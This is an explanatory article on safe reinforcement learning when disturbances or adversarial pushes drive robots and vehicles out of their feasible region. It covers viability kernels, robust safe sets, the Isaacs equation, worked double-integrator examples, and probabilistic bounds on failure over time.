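# Safe reinforcement learning when disturbances or adversaries push the agent out of its feasible region

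## Basic concepts of safe reinforcement learning and viability

Reinforcement learning builds controllers by trial and error. A program tries actions, gets a score for what follows, and changes its behaviour until the scores are high. Safe reinforcement learning also requires that certain things not happen along the way, such as a robot falling over or a car hitting a wall. Much of its theory concerns agents that start in a good position and act well from there. But wind, pushes, faulty sensors and hostile people can move an agent out of a good position however well it acts, and it is then much less clear what safety guarantees are possible.

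A walking robot that gets pushed illustrates most of the problem. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated this case in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*. A Go2, a dog-sized four-legged robot, had to walk forward while being pushed with forces of up to 50 newtons (roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag). A run failed if any corner of the torso dropped below 10 centimetres. When a trained adversary chose the pushes and nothing checked the robot's actions, the robot avoided failure in only 16% of 50 trials.

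### States, actions and rewards

The *state* is everything about the robot and its surroundings that matters for what happens next. For the simulated Go2, it is a list of 36 numbers describing the position and motion of the body and joints. At each step the controller picks an *action*, here a command to the legs, and physics turns the state and the action into the next state. A *policy* is the rule the controller uses to pick an action based on the state. It is usually a neural network and may include some randomness.

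The *reward* is a number that the designer attaches to each step, for example the distance the robot has just walked. Later rewards count for less than early ones: a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now carries the weight $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. The *value function* of a policy $\pi$ gives, for each state $s$, the discounted total that the policy will collect on average from there:

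$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

The states, actions, rewards, discount factor and rule for what comes next form a *Markov decision process*. This is the standard model, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) also starts from it. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected value, and this aim does not rule out falling. A designer can penalize falls heavily, but a policy that covers a lot of ground and occasionally falls may still outscore a careful one.

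### Safe now and already lost

The *failure set* contains the states that the robot must never visit. Its boundary is a design choice. Oh and colleagues used the height of the torso, while Wieber (2002), in *On the stability of walking systems*, gave any contact between the ground and a part other than the feet as an example of a fall. The set can be described by a *safety margin*, a number for each state that is negative exactly when the state is in the failure set. For the Go2, one suitable safety margin is the height of the lowest torso corner minus 10 centimetres. The *safe set* is everything outside the failure set, though usage varies. Ganai and colleagues, for instance, use the name only for the smaller set of states from which nothing can force the system into failure.

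A state in the safe set satisfies the constraints now, but a future violation may already be unavoidable. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, consider a car that is heading for a fixed obstacle and can slow down by at most 10 metres per second squared. From a speed of $v$ metres per second it needs $v^2/20$ metres to stop, so at 20 metres per second it needs 20 metres. If it is only 15 metres away at that speed, its safety margin (the distance to the obstacle) is still positive, and a check of the present state would find no violation. Yet even under full braking it hits the obstacle one second later at 10 metres per second, so no policy can prevent the crash.

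The *viability kernel* excludes such states. It is the set of states from which at least one policy avoids failure forever when there are no disturbances. For the car, it contains every combination of speed $v$ and distance in which the distance is at least $v^2/20$ metres. The boundary is harder to see for a legged robot. Wieber's example is a two-legged robot standing still. Its feet can push on the ground but cannot pull, so after a strong enough shove it can no longer hold its posture and has to take a step. If some step can prevent a fall, the robot is still inside the kernel. After a harder shove, no step can prevent a fall, so the robot is outside the kernel even while only its feet are touching the ground.

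A system outside the viability kernel can take a while to fail. Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Learning from Outside the Viability Kernel*, computed the kernel of a simple runner, a point mass on a springy leg. Its state at the top of each hop is a single number, the share of its energy that is potential rather than kinetic, and its only action is the angle of the leg at landing, between 0 and 30 degrees. The kernel runs from 0.675 to 1. Below 0.675, every landing angle leads either to an immediate fall or to a lower hop, so the runner may keep hopping for several steps but is "doomed to fail". This threshold depends on the available landing angles, and a wider range could enlarge the kernel but never shrink it. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, call states outside the kernel *unviable*, and in their disturbance-free setting all such states lead to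 failure in finite time.

The kernel contains every state from which the best policy could stay safe, but a particular policy may fail from many of them. Early in training, Yang and colleagues' policy for the braking car crashed from high-speed states where timely braking would have saved it. After 10,000 training iterations, the set of states it could handle was close to the largest possible. They also tested a planner that checked for collisions in steps of a tenth of a second. When it looked only a few steps ahead, it braked too late and crashed from states inside the kernel, but with ten steps the problem almost disappeared. For a real walking machine, nobody can compare a policy with the kernel this precisely because, as Wieber warned, checking whether a state is viable may require an extreme amount of computation or be impossible.

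### A budget or a condition on every state

There are two common ways to write safety into the learning problem, and they promise different things. In a *constrained Markov decision process* the designer adds a cost alongside the reward and sets a limit on its expected total. The policy should then

$$\text{maximise } J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le \kappa,$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward, $J_C$ the expected total cost and $\kappa$ the budget. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) illustrates this with an industrial process that must not overheat: each step into the hot zone incurs a high cost, and the controller has to keep the expected total below a threshold.

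The alternative is to constrain every state visited. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes this constraint as $h(x_t) \le 0$ for all $t \ge 0$, where $h$ is the safety margin with its sign reversed. A single visit to the failure set violates the constraint, even if all other runs are safe.

Suppose each fall of the robot costs 1 and the budget is an average of 0.1 per walk. A robot that falls once in one walk out of ten meets the budget, and so does one that falls twice in one walk out of twenty. If the designer discounts costs in the same way as rewards, with $\gamma = 0.99$, then a robot that is certain to fall at step 500 has an expected cost of about 0.007, well within the budget. A budget also limits only an average taken under particular conditions, and an adversary who chooses the pushes can change those conditions.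 *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) ranks a budget as weaker than a condition that must hold at every step. It distinguishes both from a *chance constraint*, which caps the probability that a run contains any failure. Even so, according to *Safe Score Matching* (2026), most methods that learn while interacting with their environment solve the budget version.

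The two formulations coincide when costs are never negative and the budget is zero, because the agent can then meet the budget only if failure has probability zero. Massiani and colleagues use a version of this fact to turn the strict condition into a penalty on failure.

If a disturbance or adversary pushes the agent into an unviable state, no policy can satisfy the strict condition from there. The condition then gives no reason to prefer a late, mild failure to an early, severe one, whereas a cost function can at least rank them.

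### Disturbances and the three zones

The viability kernel takes no account of the shove itself. To include it, the next state has to depend on a third ingredient:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, d_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ is the action and $d_t$ is the *disturbance*, which is any influence on the next state that the agent does not choose. A disturbance may be random, like a gust of wind, or deliberate. A trained policy or person that chooses disturbances to cause failure is an *adversary*. A guarantee always assumes a *disturbance set*, which contains the disturbances that can occur. Often these are all disturbances up to a maximum size, the *disturbance bound*. For the Go2, the set would be all pushes of up to 50 newtons.

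The guarantee holds only when that assumption does. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) reports experiments in which people kicked and dragged a real four-legged robot, which coped well. The guarantee covers this result only if the combined disturbances stayed within the bounds used in the calculation. Only measurement can show whether a particular kick did so.

The *robust safe set* consists of the states from which some policy avoids failure for ever against every disturbance in the assumed set. Oh and colleagues write it as

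$$\Omega^* = \{x : \exists\, \pi^u \;\; \forall\, \pi^d \;\; \forall\, t \ge 0,\;\; x_t \notin \mathcal{F}\},$$

where $\pi^u$ is the agent's policy, $\pi^d$ a policy for the disturbance and $\mathcal{F}$ the failure set. The order matters: one policy has to cope with all the disturbances, and it does not get to know in advance which will come. Papers also call this set the maximal robust safe set or the maximal robust invariant set. An equation from game theory yields it by giving each state a *safety value*, the smallest safety margin that will occur from there onwards under the best control and the worst disturbance. States with a value of zero or more belong to the set. *Feasible region* is a convenient general name for the viability kernel when there are no disturbances and for the robust safe set when there are.

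If the disturbance set includes "no push at all", the robust safe set lies inside the viability kernel, and every state is in one of three zones: inside the robust safe set, outside it but inside the kernel, or outside the kernel. Suppose ice can reduce the car's braking by 0 to 2 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the car then needs $v^2/16$ metres to stop, or 25 metres at a speed of 20 metres per second.

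| Zone | The shoved robot | The car at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Robustly safe | Some policy keeps it up through every push in the set | 25 m or more from the obstacle |
| Viable but not robustly safe | Some policy keeps it up if no push comes, but for every policy there is a bad enough series of pushes | 20 m to just under 25 m |
| Unviable | Without further pushes it fails, whatever it does | Less than 20 m |

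In the middle row, at 22 metres, the car has to brake at about 9.1 metres per second squared. It stops in time if the ice reduces its braking by 0.5, but crashes if the ice reduces it by the full 2. A negative safety value therefore means that the agent would fail under the worst disturbance, though it may survive a weaker one. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) accordingly describes failure as unavoidable "under an adverse disturbance", and Oh and colleagues claim only that outside the robust safe set no policy can *guarantee* safety against every disturbance in the disturbance set. A robot in the middle zone may walk on for hours if the pushes it meets are weak or come from a harmless direction.

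When there are disturbances, an unviable state does not always lead to failure, because a push from the right direction can set a toppling robot upright again. In the car example it still does, because ice only makes braking worse.

*Walking with Confidence* (2019) points out that a robot could estimate which shoves it can withstand if it knew its distance from the border of the set of states where it can still avoid falling. Allowing for disturbances shrinks this set. *Computation of Regions of Attraction for Hybrid Limit Cycles Using Reachability* (2022) found that, for a simulated walking robot, the set of states from which a controller could restore the normal gait became smaller when an unknown torque of limited size acted between the legs.

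An agent that starts in the robust safe set and follows the right policy stays there as long as the disturbances remain within their assumed bound. If it leaves the set, either a disturbance exceeded that bound or the policy was not as good as the theory required, and both are common on real hardware.

### Where the ideas came from

The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory from the 1970s on, with economies and living systems in mind more than machines. In *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory*, Aubin (1982) argued that nobody can predict such systems well enough to optimise them once and for all, and proposed the more modest aim of finding courses that always stay within given limits. He thought it was too early to apply the theory to engineering. Its mathematical root is a theorem that Nagumo proved in 1942, which *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*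 (Aubin, 1999) builds on. Under this theorem, roughly, a system can stay in a set if its velocity never points out of it. Aubin's notes also distinguish *viability*, where at least one possible course stays in the set, from *invariance*, where all of them do. Robust safety combines the two by requiring at least one agent policy that keeps the system in the set under all disturbances. Wieber applied the theory to walking robots, and *Viability Theory* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011) includes a chapter on robotics that also covers landing aircraft.

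The idea of treating the disturbance as an opponent comes from Rufus Isaacs, who worked from 1948 to 1954 at the RAND Corporation, then a research organisation for the US Air Force. According to MacTutor's biography *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, his colleagues kept proposing ways for a missile to chase an aircraft, and each proposal failed if the aircraft did something else. Isaacs concluded that nobody could find the best pursuit without also asking for the best escape. His 1951 report on such *differential games* included a driver trying to run down a pedestrian in a large empty car park. The robust safety problem has the same structure, with the disturbance as the driver, the controller as the pedestrian and the failure set as capture, and the equation that yields the robust safe set is now named after Isaacs. Fellow mathematicians told him the theory was too hard or not rigorous. Breitner's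 *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games* recounts that it appeared only in internal RAND papers until Isaacs published his book in 1965.

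## How a disturbance shrinks the feasible region, and when it empties it

The safety value $V$ satisfies the Isaacs equation, which Oh and colleagues write as follows for a system that moves in steps:

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\; \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \min_{d \in \mathcal{D}} V\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \Big\}$$

Here $g(x)$ is the safety margin of the present state, $f(x,u,d)$ is the next state, $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of available actions and $\mathcal{D}$ is the disturbance set. For a given action $u$, the inner minimum selects the disturbance that leads to the next state with the lowest value. The maximum then selects the action whose worst outcome is best. The outer minimum takes the smaller of that outcome and the present margin, because one failure is enough to break the constraint. Without a discount factor, a fall an hour from now counts as much as a fall now.

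*Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) derives the recursion from the definition of the safety value. The smallest margin on a path is either the current margin, $g(x)$, or the smallest margin from the next state onwards, which is the next state's safety value.

Because of the outer minimum, $V$ can never exceed $g$. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) uses this bound by training neural networks to predict only the gap $g - V$, which cannot be negative. Even a badly trained network therefore cannot classify a detected obstacle as safe.

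### Why the disturbance moves second

The maximum is outside the minimum, so the agent chooses its action first and the disturbance can depend on that action. Oh and colleagues call this an "informational advantage". The advantage is limited because the disturbance can react to the control applied so far but cannot anticipate future control (Paudel and Borquez, 2026, *Estimation-Aware Reachability*).

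Suppose a robot has to lean left or right. A push in the direction of the lean knocks it over, and a push against the lean does no harm. If the robot leans first, some push can topple it whichever way it leans, so the state has a negative value. If the push came first, the robot could always lean against it, and the value would be positive. Swapping the maximum and the minimum can therefore make an unsafe state look safe, but it cannot make a safe state look unsafe.

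This pessimistic order is justified even for gusts of wind, which don't react to what the robot does. The robot usually has to act before it can measure the push, and a guarantee against every push in the set must cover the one that happens to match the lean. Leaning at random might save the robot half the time, so it doesn't provide that guarantee.

### Why non-negative values mark the robust safe set

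If $V(x) \ge 0$, both terms inside the outer minimum are at least zero. The first term then implies that $x is not a failure state. The second implies that the agent has an action that leads to another state with $V \ge 0$ under every disturbance in $\mathcal{D}$. The same is true of that state and every later one, so an agent that keeps choosing such actions never fails. If $V(x) < 0$, every policy fails under some admissible sequence of disturbances.

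This *invariance proof* has three premises:

- The agent starts in the set.
- At every state in the set, the agent has and takes an action that keeps it in the set against all of $\mathcal{D}$.
- Every disturbance that actually occurs belongs to $\mathcal{D}$.

The recursion alone does not determine $V$. For example, if no margin is below −100, the constant function −100 also satisfies it. To find $V$, one can set $V_0 = g$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. After $k$ rounds, $V_k(x)$ is the largest margin that the agent can guarantee to keep throughout the next $k$ steps. As $k$ grows, $V_k$ never rises, and it converges to $V$, the largest function that satisfies the recursion. Li, Hu and colleagues add a discount factor close to 1 for their learning algorithm, which makes the solution unique but only approximately equal to $V$.

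For systems with few state variables, a computer can carry out these rounds on a fine grid of states. Paudel and Borquez note that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### Working backwards from failure

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor*, find the robust safe set for linear systems by collecting the states that lie outside it. They begin with the failure set $X_0$ and add every state from which the disturbance can force a failure within one step, then within two, and so on:

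$$X_k = X_0 \cup \{x : \forall u \in \mathcal{U}\;\; \exists d \in \mathcal{D},\;\; f(x,u,d) \in X_{k-1}\}$$

These are the *unrecoverable sets*. Because "for all $u$" comes before "there exists $d$", the disturbance can again depend on the action. A state belongs to $X_k$ exactly when the disturbance can cause a failure within $k$ steps whatever the agent does, or equivalently when $V_k(x) < 0$. The sets grow with $k$, and the states outside their limit form the largest robust safe set.

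Suppose a system follows $x_{t+1} = 2x_t + u_t + d_t$, where the control $u_t$ is between −1 and 1, and the agent fails if $x$ goes outside ±2. If the disturbance $d_t$ is at most 0.4 in either direction, the agent can guarantee staying within ±2 for one more step only if $|x| \le 1.3$, because $2 \times 1.3 - 1 + 0.4 = 2$. To guarantee two steps it needs $|x| \le 0.95$, and for three steps $|x| \le 0.775$. The range keeps shrinking towards ±0.6, and from any start within ±0.6 the agent can stay safe forever.

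Raising the disturbance bound slightly, to 0.6, empties the usable region. The successive ranges are ±1.2, ±0.8, ±0.6 and ±0.5, and the next round leaves nothing, because even if the control brings the number exactly to zero, a disturbance of 0.6 carries it outside ±0.5.

Li, Li and colleagues apply their method to a car that follows another car. The follower can speed up or slow down by up to 3 m/s², and the disturbance is the leader's acceleration, which they assume stays within ±1.5 m/s². The follower must stay between one and two seconds behind the leader, except at low speeds, where the rule differs. They stop the computation after ten steps of half a second each. If the unrecoverable sets are still growing at that point, a state outside them is guaranteed to be safe for only five seconds.

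### Stopping in time against a disturbance

A *double integrator* is a point that moves along a line and whose acceleration the agent controls. Li, Hu and colleagues use it as a test case because its robust safe set has an exact formula. The acceleration is $u + d$, where $u$ is the control, which lies between −1 and 1, and $d$ is the disturbance. The position $x$ and the velocity $v$ must each stay between −2 and 2, so the safe set is a square with area 16 in the plane of position and velocity. Their disturbance bound is 0.5, but the same calculation works for any bound $\delta$. Their time steps last only 0.005 seconds, so treating time as continuous changes very little.

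Consider a point moving to the right. Its best defence is to brake fully with $u = -1$, and the worst disturbance is $d = +\delta$. The point then slows down at a rate of $1 - \delta$ and needs a distance of $v^2/(2(1-\delta))$ to stop. It has to stop before it reaches position 2, so for $v \ge 0$ the condition is

$$x + \frac{v^2}{2(1-\delta)} \le 2$$

A point moving left must satisfy $x - v^2/(2(1-\delta)) \ge -2$. The robust safe set contains the states in the square that meet the condition for their direction of travel.

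One can check directly that full braking holds the boundary. For a point moving to the right, the left-hand side of the condition changes at the rate

$$v\left(1 + \frac{u+d}{1-\delta}\right)$$

With $u = -1$ and any disturbance up to $\delta$, this rate is zero or negative, so the point cannot cross the boundary. Beyond the boundary, a constant disturbance of $+\delta$ carries the point past position 2 even under full braking. With no disturbance, these boundaries are the parabolas that *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (2023) gives for a double integrator under full braking.

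At the state $x = 1$, $v = 1$, the current margin is 1 for any disturbance bound $\delta$. Without disturbances, the point can stop at 1.5, so the state's safety value is 0.5. With $\delta = 0.5$, the point needs a distance of 1 to stop in the worst case, which brings it exactly to the limit, so the value is zero. With $\delta = 0.9$, it needs a distance of 5, so the worst disturbance carries it to position 6 and the value is −4.

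The area of the region is $16 - 8/(3(1-\delta))$ for $\delta$ up to 0.5, and $\tfrac{16}{3}\sqrt{8(1-\delta)}$ from there to 1.

| Disturbance bound $\delta$ | Braking left in the worst case | Highest safe speed at the centre | Area of the region (out of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 10.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 4.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 1.5 |

A larger disturbance set can never enlarge the feasible region. *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) states the general rule that a robust invariant set remains one if the agent gains control options or the disturbance loses some. Here, the fastest states become unsafe first as $\delta$ grows. A point at rest anywhere between the limits remains robustly safe for every $\delta$ below 1, but the maximum speed it can safely reach falls.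 The region's area shrinks more steeply as $\delta$ approaches 1, so a small error in the assumed bound changes the area far more at $\delta = 0.95$ than at $\delta = 0.2$.

### When no state is safe

At $\delta = 1$ the disturbance can cancel the control. If the point is already moving to the right, a disturbance of +1 keeps its speed from ever falling, and it eventually crosses the limit. If the point is at rest, the agent must choose a control at each step before it knows the disturbance. If the control is zero or positive, the disturbance can push right, and if it is negative, the disturbance can push left. The point therefore gains some speed within one step, and the disturbance can then prevent it from slowing down. This makes the region empty, except in idealised continuous time, where the agent reacts instantly and the resting states remain feasible as a line with no area.

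*Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) has the same threshold. It uses full braking as a backup for a double integrator with the same control limits, and the backup works only while the disturbance bound is below 1.

With $\delta = 1.5$, the disturbance can force the agent past its position or speed limit within about 2.8 seconds from any start. Suppose the agent is at rest in the centre and the disturbance pushes steadily to the right. Even under full braking, the agent accelerates to the right at 0.5, so its position after $t$ seconds is at least $0.25t^2$. It reaches 2 after $\sqrt{8}$ seconds, or about 2.8, and any other control gets it there sooner or breaks the speed limit first. For any other start, consider where the agent would be after $\sqrt{8}$ seconds if it kept its initial velocity. If it would be in the right half of the line, a steady push to the right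 forces it out by then, and otherwise a steady push to the left does. Closer to the threshold, failure is just as certain but takes longer, and with $\delta = 1.01$ the agent can last up to 20 seconds.

"Stronger than the control" is the right threshold for the double integrator but not for every system. Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, derive disturbance sizes above which a linear system certainly has no robust safe set. In the simplest version of their result, a deviation grows by a factor $\lambda$ at each step, the control can shift it by up to $c$, the disturbance can shift it by up to $w$, and the safe range is $\pm b$. If the range is wide compared with the control ($\lambda b > c$), the region is empty when

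$$w > \frac{c}{\lambda} \;\text{ for } \lambda \ge 1, \qquad w > c + (1-\lambda)\,b \;\text{ for } 0 < \lambda < 1$$

For the number that doubles, $\lambda = 2$ and $c = 1$, so the threshold is 0.5. A disturbance more than half as strong as the control empties the feasible region because the system doubles each deviation before the control can respond. Widening the safe range would not help, since the threshold does not depend on $b$ when deviations grow. If the number instead halves at each step and the safe range is ±4, the threshold is 3, so the agent can withstand disturbances up to three times as strong as its control.

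Trodden and colleagues' formulas give a disturbance size that is sufficient to empty the region, but smaller disturbances can empty it too. When they tried a double integrator with steps of one time unit, the region emptied at a disturbance slightly below the predicted size.

### Three ways the guarantee fails

If the disturbances are too strong for the agent's control, the feasible region is empty and no starting state is safe. Every non-empty set of non-failure states then contains at least one state where, whatever the agent does, some disturbance can push it out of the set. Better training or a more accurate safety value cannot change this. The designer has to give the agent stronger control, reduce the disturbances, relax the limits where that helps, or promise less than permanent safety. Unbounded random noise usually empties the region too, because it can produce a push of any size.

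In other cases the region exists, but the real disturbance exceeds the assumed bound and so falls outside $\mathcal{D}$. Suppose a designer plans for $\delta = 0.5$ and the double integrator reaches position 1 at speed 1, on the boundary of the robust safe set for that bound. If the disturbance is really 0.8, full braking slows the integrator at a rate of only 0.2, and it crosses the position limit at a speed of about 0.77. A smaller robust safe set exists for 0.8, with an area of about 6.7, but a policy that brakes only at the boundary for 0.5 may already have left it.

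Exceeding the bound once does not always do harm, and how long a push lasts can matter as much as how strong it is. Suppose the point is at rest in the centre, with a policy for $\delta = 0.5$, and a push of 3 acts on it while it brakes. After half a second it is at position 0.25 with speed 1, still inside the region. After one second it is at position 1 with speed 2, and it cannot stop in time even if every disturbance ceases.

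In simulations for *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (2026), a double integrator left the region covered by its controller after two time steps when the disturbance exceeded the tolerated size. The same thing happened to a real quadrotor in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017). About 45 seconds into the flight, the experimenters switched on a fan that their disturbance model did not include, and the quadrotor repeatedly struck the ground. In another run, the system also checked whether its measurements still fitted the model. It detected the mismatch near the floor, switched to the safety controller and stayed within its limits. The following car has a similar weakness, since the car ahead brakes much harder than 1.5 metres per second squared in an emergency stop.

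The agent can also start outside the region, or something can put it there, which breaks the premise that it starts inside. A person may launch a drone too close to a wall, or an earlier gust may have carried it there. The theorem for a *safety filter*, a run-time check that replaces dangerous actions, has the same condition. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) states that the filtered system has to start inside the filter's invariant set.

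Sensor errors can keep the agent from detecting such a start. Suppose the double integrator is at position 1 and its sensor reports a speed of 1 when the true speed is 1.2. With $\delta = 0.5$, the reported speed puts the agent on the boundary, where it could still stop in time, but at its true speed the worst disturbance would carry it to position 2.44. Paudel and Borquez warn that a filter that relies on estimates may intervene only after the true state has become unsafe, and that this risk grows with sensor noise. Their method enlarges the failure set when the estimate is uncertain. It limits the probability of failure at each instant, but not over a whole run.

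Like the car on ice, the agent may still stay safe if the disturbance is weaker. Full braking stops it in time if the push to the right never exceeds 0.28. The safety value of its true state is −0.44, so under the worst disturbance the best control limits the overshoot to 0.44.

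## What can be guaranteed when permanent safety is impossible

Engineers often model wind, rough ground and sensor error with a normal distribution (the bell curve), which makes large disturbances rare but sets no maximum size. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues point out in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) that a system under such *unbounded* disturbances leaves any bounded set with probability one if it runs forever. Eventually a disturbance is large enough to push the system out, whatever the agent does. A designer can still limit the probability of failure over a fixed period. If the disturbances have a maximum size, the designer can instead limit how far the agent strays outside the safe region.

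### Why failure is certain in the long run

Suppose that at every state in the set, and for every action, the chance of leaving at the next step is at least some fixed number $p > 0$. The chance of still being inside after one step is then at most $1-p$, after two steps at most $(1-p)^2$, and so on:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{never left within } K \text{ steps}) \le (1-p)^K$$

The right-hand side shrinks to zero as $K$ grows, so the agent leaves eventually with probability one.

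Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, give the example $x_{k+1} = u_k + d_k$, where the noise $d_k$ has a standard deviation of 1 and $x$ must stay between −1 and 1. Even with the best action, $u_k = 0$, which aims for the middle of the range, the noise carries $x$ out of the range about 32% of the time, and the chance of staying in range for ten steps is about 2%.

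The argument also works when no single push can cause a failure. If failure requires a gust lasting $N$ steps, one can count blocks of $N$ steps instead of single steps. The result therefore extends to bounded random disturbances when the robust safe set is empty, provided that the probability of a sequence bad enough to cause failure never falls below some fixed positive value.

The fixed minimum $p$ is essential. If the chance of leaving is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, the agent has a 50% chance of never leaving, although every step carries some risk. The risk can shrink this way if the noise decreases over time, or if the set has no outer edge and the agent keeps moving away from danger, as when a drone flies away from the only obstacle.

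There is another exception in continuous time. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (Clark and Fan, 2023) refuted a published theorem that promised permanent safety with probability one. The counterexample was Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, which satisfies the theorem's condition but still leaves the safe region. The paper also found that permanent safety is possible if the push away from the boundary, relative to the variance of the noise, grows fast enough as the distance $h$ to the boundary shrinks. Growth like $1/h^2$ is enough, but growth like $1/\sqrt{h}$ is not, even though that push also becomes infinitely strong at the boundary. A robot cannot rely on this exception because real motors have limited force and receive new commands only at intervals.

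### Mean time to failure

If the chance of failure is $p$ at every step, the average number of steps until failure is $1/p$. A robot that makes 50 decisions a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, lasts 20,000 seconds on average, or about 5.6 hours. It has a 16% chance of failing within the first hour and a 99% chance of failing within a day. The risk per step would have to be about one in 430 million for the robot to have a 99% chance of lasting a day.

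A walking robot is more likely to fall just after a stumble, so its risk varies from step to step. Roboticists call a robot *metastable* if it can keep up a regular gait for a long time but is certain to fall eventually. After a short while, such a robot settles into a typical mix of good and bad steps. Its average risk per step then hardly changes, so mean time to failure is a natural way to describe its reliability.

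Suppose a steady robot stumbles once in 1,000 footsteps. After a stumble, it regains its balance at the next footstep with probability 0.9 and otherwise falls. The mean numbers of footsteps until a fall satisfy

$$m_{\text{steady}} = 1 + 0.999\, m_{\text{steady}} + 0.001\, m_{\text{stumbling}}, \qquad m_{\text{stumbling}} = 1 + 0.9\, m_{\text{steady}}$$

The solution is a mean of 10,010 footsteps for the steady robot and 9,010 for the stumbling one, or 83 and 75 minutes at two footsteps a second. The mean is a poor guide to immediate danger, because these values are close even though the stumbling robot has a 10% chance of falling at its next step. It is more useful for comparing designs. Raising the chance of recovery from 90% to 99% increases the steady robot's mean to about 100,000 footsteps, and making stumbles ten times rarer has almost the same effect.

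A mean can also hide early failures. If half of all robots fail immediately and the other half last 11 hours, the mean is still about 5.5 hours.

### Bounding the probability of failure within K steps

Many tasks have a fixed length, such as a ten-minute flight. For these, the useful quantity is the *K-step exit probability*,

$$P_K(x_0) = \mathbb{P}\big(h(x_k) < 0 \text{ for some } k \le K\big)$$

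Here $x_0$ is the starting state, and $h$ is a function, such as the safety margin, that is negative exactly when the state is outside the set where the agent should stay.

This probability covers the whole run. The method in *Safe Exploration Method for Reinforcement Learning under Existence of Disturbance* (Okawa, Sasaki and colleagues, 2022) instead guarantees that a learning agent satisfies its limits with a chosen probability at each time step. With a 99% guarantee per step, the chance of at least one violation in 100 steps can be as high as 63% if violations at different steps are independent, and can be higher still if they are not.

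Researchers can rarely calculate $P_K$ exactly, so they try to prove an upper bound on it. The training method RESPO learns to estimate the probability of violation but doesn't prove a bound. The main tool for proving one is the *supermartingale*, a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. An example is a gambler's money in games that are fair or favour the casino. If the gambler starts with $10 and cannot borrow, the chance of ever having more than $1,000 is at most 1%. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop on passing $1,000 and end up with more than $10 on average, which is impossible in such games. *Ville's inequality* is the general rule that a supermartingale that starts at $W_0$ and never becomes negative has at most a $W_0/\lambda$ chance of ever exceeding $\lambda$.

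Cosner and colleagues use this inequality to bound the exit probability. Their theorem, in its simplest form, has four assumptions:

- The function $h$ is continuous and never exceeds some number $M > 0$.
- The starting state is known.
- The disturbances are independent draws from one known distribution.
- For some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the controller ensures from every state that $\mathbb{E}[h(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k] \ge \alpha\, h(x_k)$.

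A function $h$ that satisfies the last condition is a *stochastic barrier function*. Inside the set, the expected margin then shrinks by at most a share $1-\alpha$ per step, and the exit probability satisfies

$$P_K(x_0) \le 1 - \frac{h(x_0)}{M}\,\alpha^K$$

The proof uses $W_k = M\alpha^{-K} - \alpha^{-k} h(x_k)$, which is nonnegative up to step $K$ because $h$ never exceeds $M$. The fourth assumption makes $W_k$ a supermartingale. If $h(x_k)$ is negative at some step, $W_k$ exceeds $M\alpha^{-K}$. By Ville's inequality, the probability of this is at most $W_0/(M\alpha^{-K})$, which equals the bound. The idea goes back to Harold Kushner's work in the 1960s.

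In the one-line example above, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 1. Let $h = 1 - x^2$, so $M = 1$. If the agent always aims for the middle, the expected next value of $h$ is $1 - 0.2^2 = 0.96$, so the condition holds with $\alpha = 0.96$. For an agent that starts in the middle, the bound is 18.5% over 5 steps and 98.3% over 100.

The true probabilities are only 0.0003% and 0.006%, because the noise would have to exceed five standard deviations. The bound is loose because it uses only the average of $h$ and doesn't account for how rare large disturbances are. It also rises as the starting margin shrinks, so an agent that starts with half the maximum margin gets a bound of at least 50%, even for zero steps. Cosner and colleagues describe their bound as often quite conservative in practice.

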